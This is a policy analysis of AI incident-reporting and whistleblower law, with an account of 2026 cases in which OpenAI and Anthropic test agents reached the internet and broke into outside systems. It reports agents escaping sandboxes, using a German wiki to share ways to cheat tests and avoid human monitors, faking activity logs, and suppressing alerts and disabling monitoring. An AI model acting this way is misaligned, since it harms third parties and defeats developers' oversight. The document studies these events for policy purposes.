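New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which might let it cover some near misses without a new law. SB 53 gives California's office no similar power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

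## Employees of AI companies: what they may report and what it earns them

An engineer who finds that an unreleased model can break into water utilities may know about a danger the developer has no duty to report. California and the European Union protect some employees who report problems at AI companies from retaliation, such as being fired or demoted. A bill in the US Congress would extend this protection to more employees, but neither the bill nor the existing laws provide a monetary award for reporting.

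### Two groups of employees in California

California already barred employers from punishing employees who reported a violation of the law to the government or a manager. SB 53 gave employees of AI developers more violations to report, such as a developer not reporting a critical safety incident or a large developer not following its own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, calls this the act's major success.

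A smaller group, which the act calls covered employees, can also report dangers when no law has been broken. Their jobs must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

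The engineer in the water-utility example is probably covered if they test models for hacking ability. But the law protects the report only if the engineer reasonably believes that the danger meets SB 53's high bar for a catastrophic risk. The danger probably doesn't meet that bar if criminals would have to direct the attack. A salesperson who saw the same test results could report them safely only if the developer also seemed to have broken a law.

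The Institute for Law & AI notes that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will define covered employees. The act does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The 15-day reporting deadline also affects when most employees can safely report to the state. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident on March 1 that poses no imminent danger to life. On March 10 the developer has not yet broken the law by staying silent, so an ordinary employee has no violation to report. By March 17 the deadline has passed, and an employee who reasonably believes the developer hasn't reported the incident can report the violation. The developer therefore has about two weeks to report before most of its staff safely can. Once it has reported, it also has a reason to tell them,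 so that they don't report it for missing the deadline.

Large developers must run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must update the reporting employee every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employee reports is due on January 1, 2027.

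### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792; House version H.R.3460) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no numerical threshold for the harm.

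Employees could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with double back pay and legal costs. They would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), and neither version appears to have passed since. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the final version would include the amendment. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will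 have to start again.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill, but it and another research group have proposed changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly. The company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the law didn't apply.

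The wording could also delay reports. An engineer who discovers a danger on Monday can't know that day whether the company will respond well, so waiting is legally safer. On a strict reading, even telling a manager on Monday might not qualify, because the company has not yet failed to act. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who report violations of state AI laws, and outside evaluators who have access to a model under a written agreement. They want the bill to mention shares explicitly, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes them. Shares make up about half of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to self-reported data. Suppose a fired engineer loses $280,000 in salary and $2 million in shares that the company had promised but not yet handed over. If a court counts only salary,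 double back pay is $560,000, about a quarter of the loss. If it counts the shares too, double back pay is $4.56 million.

### European protection and its limits

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, the directive protects anyone who learned of a violation through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report to the company, a public authority, or both at once.

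The directive protects people who go public after the company or authority has failed to act adequately, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public immediately because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Like the deadline in coordinated disclosure, the three-month limit gives the authority a reason to act before the facts come out.

The AI Office also runs an anonymous online channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, for people with a professional connection to the developers it supervises. The office promises to acknowledge each report within seven working days and to describe its follow-up, normally within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

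The engineer in the water-utility example would still have to identify a suspected violation of the AI Act, such as a failure to reduce serious risks. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models a company uses only internally. The directive also works through national laws, which may take time to reflect the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
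|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not law | In force through national laws |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees and contractors | Anyone with a work connection |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones, and only for safety staff | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No |
| Going to the press | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protection under some conditions |
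| Award | None | None | None |

### Why protection should not depend on being first

Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General on Monday that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident, and on Thursday a colleague sends the logs that prove it. A reward program might reasonably pay only the engineer, because the authority needs to buy the information only once. But if the law protected only original reports, the developer could fire the colleague for confirming the engineer's report.

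The colleague also could not check whether it was safe to report, because other people's reports are confidential. The company might remove everyone's protection by reporting the incident itself. An employee who then told the authority that the company had left out the worst part would have to argue about which facts were new.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide to best practice, recommends protecting reports even if someone has already disclosed the information. It recommends that protection not depend on the employee's motive, the time since the event or whether the report was spoken or written. It warns that employers often use earlier disclosures and mixed motives to defeat otherwise valid claims.

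Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly addresses whether employees are protected when they report something already known. Courts would probably interpret SB 53 as protecting them, because its language is similar to that of California's general whistleblower law. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the general law protects an employee even if the person receiving the report already knows about the violation, in a case about a bartender who had complained to a nightclub owner about unpaid wages. For civil servants, a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the law protecting them didn't cover reports of publicly known information, but Congress reversed that rule in 2012.

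Ganz and Koch would also protect reports that are part of someone's normal job. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety tester who warned about a model was only doing assigned work and so was not protected. A reward program has more reason to treat such staff differently, because the company already pays them to find dangers, and a large reward for reporting outside the company might tempt them to hold back their findings until they could claim it.

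### Protecting only reports of broken policy

A 2025 draft report by a California working group on AI seemed to suggest protecting employees who report legal but risky conduct only if that conduct broke company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI argued, in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies.

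Suppose two developers each release a model that can break into water utilities. One has a policy against releasing such models, and the other promises only to "consider security risks". The public faces the same danger from both, but only employees at the first company could safely report it, because only that company clearly broke its own policy. That company could reduce its exposure by making its policy vaguer. Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers, whatever the company's policy says.

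Under SB 53, covered employees can report a catastrophic danger even if the developer has followed all its policies, so what they can report depends little on how strict those policies are. Other employees can report only violations of the law, so a strict safety framework still gives them more to report than a vague one. SB 53 reduces this difference by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers specified subjects, but each developer decides much of what it promises.

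### Speaking out at OpenAI

In 2024, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After press coverage in May, OpenAI removed such terms from future contracts and released most former employees from them, according to AIWI. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks.

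In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. Press reports said the complaint accused OpenAI of making staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to report. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

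The complaint concerned contracts, so it doesn't show how a regulator would handle a report of a dangerous model. The complaint could rely on an SEC rule that bars companies from impeding contact with the agency, even if nobody stays silent as a result. The AI bill would only stop a company from enforcing such a contract after an employee had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want to ban these contracts themselves, because many employees would never risk testing them in court.

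In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. They deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain by November 13.

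The public doesn't know exactly what the three discussed, so it is too early to call this retaliation. Even if they described a serious danger, SB 53's new protections don't cover reports to an outside research group, and the federal bill's wouldn't either. An employee who wants an expert's opinion before going to the government therefore takes a legal risk. One way to avoid that risk is AIWI's service, which puts anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information.

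### Whether to pay for safety reports

The main argument for a reward is that it raises the chance that someone else will report an incident before a silent company does. The earlier company, with F at 100 and R at 70, reports only if h exceeds about 5.7% a week. If ten employees know about an incident and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any week, while everyone else together has a 2% chance, h is about 3.9% and the company waits. If a reward doubled each employee's chance to 0.4%, h would rise to just over 5.8% and the company would report.

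Protection can have the same effect if fear keeps employees quiet. But even a good law compensates them only after a lawsuit, and it can't guarantee that another AI company will hire them. A reward could cover some of that risk. Gitau and colleagues suggest releasing shares early as part of the remedy for retaliation, and compare the effect to that of an SEC award. However, an employee whose company did not retaliate would receive nothing extra.

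A reward could also attract weak claims. SEC and False Claims Act awards depend on a successful case, which filters out most bad tips. If a program paid for reports of dangers that broke no law, officials would have to judge each danger themselves, and reports could pile up as they did at the bug bounty programs.

Secrets are a bigger problem in AI than in most industries. An employee hoping for a large payment has a reason to copy as much evidence as possible, which might include instructions for an attack or details that a rival could use. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, partly to protect trade secrets. This would reduce the risk of leaks after a report arrives, but it wouldn't stop an employee from taking too much.

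Rewards might also lead employees to bypass the people who could fix the problem fastest. A security team can restrict a dangerous model within hours, while a state office might take days to find someone who understands the report. The SEC's 120-day rule reduces this problem by letting employees report internally first without losing their place in line. If only the first report earned money, safety researchers might also stop sharing early findings with each other.

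Internal reporting helps only if managers listen, though. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. A reward for reporting outside the company might have made it riskier for executives to give that answer.

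The case for paying employees who report is strongest when their company has hidden an incident it was legally required to report. Officials can check whether the company reported by the deadline, and the company has already had a chance to report it. A warning about what a model might do is harder to verify, and a frightened employee may need a secure way to report and job protection more than a payment.

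## The 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions: who disclosed what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own test records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other organizations. No US AI law required either company to announce the intrusions, so the timing of their disclosures shows how developers behave when disclosure is largely voluntary.

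### From the first warning to the announcement

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report on August 26. The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
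- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 4, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.
- On July 6, OpenAI told the maker of that service's software about a flaw the agents had used. It restarted the tests on July 7.
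- From July 11 to July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents.
- On July 20, it linked them to the break-in and told Hugging Face.
- On July 21, it told the public.

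OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the time OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it had almost no chance of keeping the matter quiet.

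OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later said in a lawsuit that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. Both versions are partly right, because OpenAI's alert started the investigation but Hugging Face's reply confirmed whom the agents had attacked.

The announcement did not mention the July 4 outage. OpenAI described the outage in a conference talk on August 5, and the August 26 report added that staff had noticed signs of trouble in May and June. OpenAI had no obvious need to publish those details, and they made the company look worse.

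METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report with Redwood Research on the same day. OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore useful evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show when OpenAI should have known.

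### When a deadline would have started

The table counts from each date a regulator might treat as the discovery trigger. It uses May 26 for the late May observation because OpenAI gives only an approximate date.

| Possible discovery trigger | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Days until the public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: a team sees agents reaching the internet | May 29 | June 10 | 56 |
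| June 27: staff trace an alert to the hacking test | June 30 | July 12 | 24 |
| July 5: responders find that agents control an internal service | July 8 | July 20 | 16 |
| July 19: a new alert starts an investigation | July 22 | August 3 | 2 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | July 23 | August 4 | 1 |

If the period started on July 19 or 20, OpenAI met both deadlines easily, assuming a public announcement counts as a report. If it started on July 5, OpenAI missed the 15-day deadline by one day, and if it started in May or June, OpenAI missed both by more than a week. A spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no dates.

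The first three dates, though, concern an earlier near miss, in which agents got out of a closed test. The break-in at Hugging Face did not begin until July 11. If a law had covered the near miss and allowed 72 hours from July 5, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the break-in began. Under a 15-day rule, it could have waited until July 20, a week after the break-in ended. The 72-hour rule would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what the agents had been doing before the break-in, and that person might have asked the team that had noticed them in May, even if officials could not have done anything useful in three days.

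OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A European regulator might not accept that excuse, since the Irish authority rejected a similar one in the Twitter case. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 about an attack by an autonomous AI agent. If a regulator decided that OpenAI should have suspected its own agents then, the 72 hours would have run out on July 20, a day before the announcement.

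Up to 56 days passed between the first sign and OpenAI's announcement, and all but the last came before OpenAI understood what had happened. Self-report credit could have shortened the delay by at most that one day, unless the prospect of it had also led OpenAI to investigate the earlier signs more thoroughly.

### Below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The only reporting category that could still apply was the one for models that deceive their developer.

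KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower, because it covers deception in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Sixteen days after Snow gave his answer, METR reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. California could still decide that the episode did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

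The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered this incident.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

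*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, on a possible commercial motive for OpenAI's request. OpenAI had already started paying for better monitoring, and smaller rivals would find it harder to afford the same requirement. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and OpenAI could have had both commercial and safety motives.

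A duty to monitor would reduce a company's incentive to leave its test logs unread, because doing so would no longer save money. The duty alone would not make the company report what it found. OpenAI's definition was also narrow enough to exclude an episode that became public two weeks later.

### The German wiki

On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers that anyone could edit. As Seetharaman and Satter describe in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents, which used the pages to share ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitors. Two of the researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd. They had found the site in late August while searching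 the internet for unauthorized agents.

The agents started posting on DseWiki on May 24, according to Willison. A volunteer moderator noticed on June 2 and began deleting the pages. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, then stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5, but it is unclear when the company first knew. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of the episode some weeks before the story appeared. The researchers think OpenAI probably knew in June, because visitors with links to the company came to the site shortly before the agents stopped. The delay was 75 days if OpenAI knew by June 22, or a few weeks if it learned in August.

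*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and said it resembled others the company had already disclosed. The company argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events and promised to publish its own framework. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet.

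OpenAI had also told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that break-in. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the August 26 report, but OpenAI could have described it separately. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, the company had said only that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the break-in, and that agents had used "a few accounts" in other tests. OpenAI could have truthfully said both things even if it already knew about the wiki.

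Others began looking once the story was out, and by September 9 researchers had traced the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). A week later OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On October 16 it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these as critical, but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

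### What OpenAI told the European Union

On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI told the Commission before or after the Reuters story.

The legal reason for the report is also unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice obviously applied. OpenAI may have filed the report to be safe. The Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only a month earlier, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

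The Next Web also notes that the AI Act's duty to report applies only after a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model, never meant for release, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already selling a version of that model with more safeguards. The Commission has not said publicly how it interprets the rule in such a case.

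If OpenAI reported before September 4, it told a regulator in confidence about something it was keeping from the public. This would fit the earlier argument that a confidential report is less damaging to a developer than a public one. It would also mean that Europe's reporting duty, though vague, led to a report that no American law had required.

### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said in September that OpenAI had refused to answer. Individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply, but a state attorney general can issue a subpoena. California's attorney general,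 Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the lawsuit uses the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The lawsuit does not rely on SB 53. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

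OpenAI supplied much of the evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the company's own statements in several ways:

- OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. The state cites this as proof of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring.
- OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state calls those assurances misleading.
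- The state says that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had described such signs in its August report.
- The state cites the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the same report covers.
- OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state also quotes later OpenAI publications, two of which Boone (2026) mentions in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published a research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise.

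OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in, including detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

But the state is also suing over what OpenAI has not revealed. By the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The court has not ruled on these allegations, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

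The size of the fines would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer.

The effect on other developers depends on which part of the case they notice. If they conclude that a lawsuit like this one adds 20 to the penalty for being caught hiding an incident, F in the earlier example rises from 100 to 120 and the threshold for reporting falls from 5.7% a week to 3.4%. If they conclude that an honest report would bring the same lawsuit, R also rises by 20 and the threshold rises to about 6.3%. California's complaint supports both conclusions because it cites OpenAI's admissions as well as its silence.

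### Anthropic's four intrusions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) begins with OpenAI's announcement of July 21. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and started searching 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. By July 24 it had found three intrusions, the earliest from April. On July 27 it told the three organizations and the outside company that had run the tests with it, and on July 30 it told the public.

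In the most serious case, a model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. It recognized that the company was real but did not stop. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen there to go further into the company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's web application but stopped after working out that its target was real.

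Anthropic told the victims three days after finding the intrusions, and the public after six. As with OpenAI, recognition took much longer. Anthropic found the intrusions more than three months after the first of the three occurred. Hugging Face caught its intruder and forced disclosure, but Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing and might never have discovered the activity or connected it to Anthropic.

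In its post, Anthropic compared its case favorably with OpenAI's. It praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways in which its own case was "quite different". Anthropic said that it had found the problem through its own search, that its models had not had to break out of anything to reach the internet, and that its newest model had stopped. It attributed the intrusions mainly to a misconfigured test and less to the models.

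The July account was incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic published an assessment of how well the models' behavior had matched its intentions, and added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said its first search had missed a set of test records that also involved internet access. Preparing material for an outside review by METR helped it find those records in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

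Anthropic was less forthcoming with Congress. On August 24, it responded to questions Casar had sent on August 10. On September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. In particular, it had not addressed how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year. OpenAI later gave California a rough count for its own tests.

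The visa applications that Anthropic reported on October 8 affected the federal government, so Anthropic could not warn the victim without informing the authorities. The White House then demanded reports from every AI company, which shows how quickly one developer's disclosure can change what others have to do.

### Why the disclosures came together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within a few weeks of each other that their models had accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* places Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures days after OpenAI's. Some of the misbehavior began before July. Anthropic's four cases went back to January, and OpenAI's agents had been active on the German wiki in May.

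Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look for intrusions, and the dates are consistent with that. This explains much of the timing. Companies find more old incidents when they search for them, so several disclosures can come close together even if no one hid anything. But the search explains only how Anthropic found the intrusions, and Anthropic still had to decide whether to announce them.

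Fear of exposure is the best explanation for OpenAI's announcement on July 21, because Hugging Face already had the evidence and the police had a complaint. The same motive fits OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki episode, which came a day after Reuters published. It fits Anthropic less well, because its victims had not noticed the intrusions. But dozens of employees and an outside testing company may have known about them by late July, and once Anthropic told the victims, any of them could have gone to the press.

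OpenAI's earlier admission may also have made disclosure less damaging for Anthropic, which could present its intrusions as milder than a break-in that people were already discussing. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) described the problem OpenAI soon faced as one that was costing it millions. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic benefited from disclosing second.

These motives are hard to separate because OpenAI's announcement strengthened all of them on the same day. For example, another developer with an undisclosed incident, F at 100, R at 70 and h at 3% a week would have waited, because h was below the threshold of 5.7%. A rival's admission might then lower R to 55, reducing the threshold to about 3.4%, and raise h to 4% as journalists begin to investigate. Either change alone would leave the company silent, but together they would lead it to report, and even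 its executives might not know which had mattered more.

Some evidence also points to sincere openness. OpenAI published the May and June warnings, which helped California sue it. On July 20, before it went public about Hugging Face, it also announced that another unreleased model had escaped from a test and posted to the software site GitHub. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims had missed. But the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's July announcement was public relations first and an admission second, since it also advertised how capable the company's models were. OpenAI's silence about the wiki, and about more than 50 incidents it had reported to California but not to the public, also suggests that openness is not the full explanation.

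The best test would be an incident that a developer found and announced when no rival had just disclosed one, no outsider was investigating and no victim had complained. None of the main disclosures between July and October clearly meets all these conditions. Anthropic announced its fourth intrusion five days after the Reuters story, when METR was about to receive the records that contained it. OpenAI's disclosures in September and October followed weeks of searching by volunteers and, later, a state subpoena.

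The developers that stayed silent are even harder to judge. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no similar events, which did not mean that none had occurred. They may have contained their models better, not searched for incidents, or found something and decided to wait.

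## Which rules would bring AI reports in sooner

Employees, victims and outside evaluators might expose an incident that an AI developer hides, but the law gives the developer almost no benefit for reporting it first.

| Case | Who else might report first | What being first or early earns | What starts the deadline | What still deters reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cartels | Other members, employees | Immunity from prosecution, lower damages | The company's board or lawyers learning of the cartel | Customers' lawsuits, liability abroad |
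| Other corporate crime | Employees, journalists | Possibly no prosecution | Learning of the misconduct | Lawsuits, years of legal bills |
| Cybersecurity breaches | Attackers, customers, researchers | Nothing | Awareness, reasonable belief or judging the breach material | Publicity, lawsuits |
| Software flaws | Other finders | A bounty | No deadline for the finder | The finder's legal risk |
| Pilots' mistakes | Controllers, colleagues | A waiver for any report within ten days | The mistake, or when the pilot should have known of it | Little, because the FAA never sees the report |
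| Airlines' violations | FAA inspectors, employees | No penalty | Detecting the problem | The FAA can use a rejected report as evidence |
| State AI laws | Employees, victims, evaluators | Nothing | Discovery or reasonable belief | Publicity, lawsuits, fines for what the report reveals |
| The 2026 AI intrusions | Victims, researchers, journalists | No legal benefit | No US deadline | Lawsuits that quote the company's admissions |

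In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Several changes could make them report sooner. The next table tests some of these changes on the company from the earlier examples, with F at 100, R at 70, g at 1% a week and b at 1. The threshold is the weekly chance of exposure above which the company reports at once.

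| Change | Effect on the waiting condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.7% |
| A duty to keep logs for longer | g falls to 0.2% | 3.8% |
| A bond of 30, lost if the company hides an incident | F rises to 130 | 2.8% |
| A marker | b falls to 0 | 2.3% |
| Self-report credit | R falls to 40 | 2.3% |
| A marker and credit | b falls to 0 and R to 40 | 0.7% |
| A marker, credit and longer logs | All three | 0.1% |

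The chance of exposure within a year is about 95% if the weekly chance is 5.7%, and about 30% if it is 0.7%. A marker combined with credit would therefore bring in reports of incidents that would probably have stayed secret.

### A short first notice

To get a marker, a developer might have to give only the date, the model, the systems it reached and whether the activity has stopped. The developer would then keep its credit even if an employee or a victim reported the same facts while it was investigating. California already accepts brief first reports but gives no credit for sending them early.

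On July 5, 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They could have reported that in a short notice the same day, without knowing how it connected to what other staff had seen in May.

A marker also addresses an objection from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if a deadline assumes the company has already found the cause. With a marker, the company could have a day or two to report what happened and another two weeks to explain why.

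b would probably not fall to zero, because a notice about a false alarm could leak or lead to awkward questions from the authority. If b fell only to 0.3, the threshold would be 3.3% instead of 2.3%.

If notices are cheap, companies could also flood the authority with them. Suppose a notice costs $20,000 to prepare, and one in a hundred odd test results reveals an incident for which credit is worth $30 million. Each notice is then worth $300,000 on average, so a company has a financial incentive to file one for every odd result. The Antitrust Division avoids this by requiring some evidence of a violation before it grants a marker. An AI authority could require a confirmed event, such as a model using a password it had no permission to use. It could also let markers expire after two weeks and close the case without a record if nothing had gone wrong.

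### Credit that shrinks with delay

In the table, credit lowers the threshold as much as a marker does, but it weakens deterrence much more. If h is 3%, a company that keeps quiet can expect to pay 75, leaving aside the value of investigating. It reports under either rule, but it pays 70 with only a marker and 40 with credit, so credit gives it less reason to prevent the incident.

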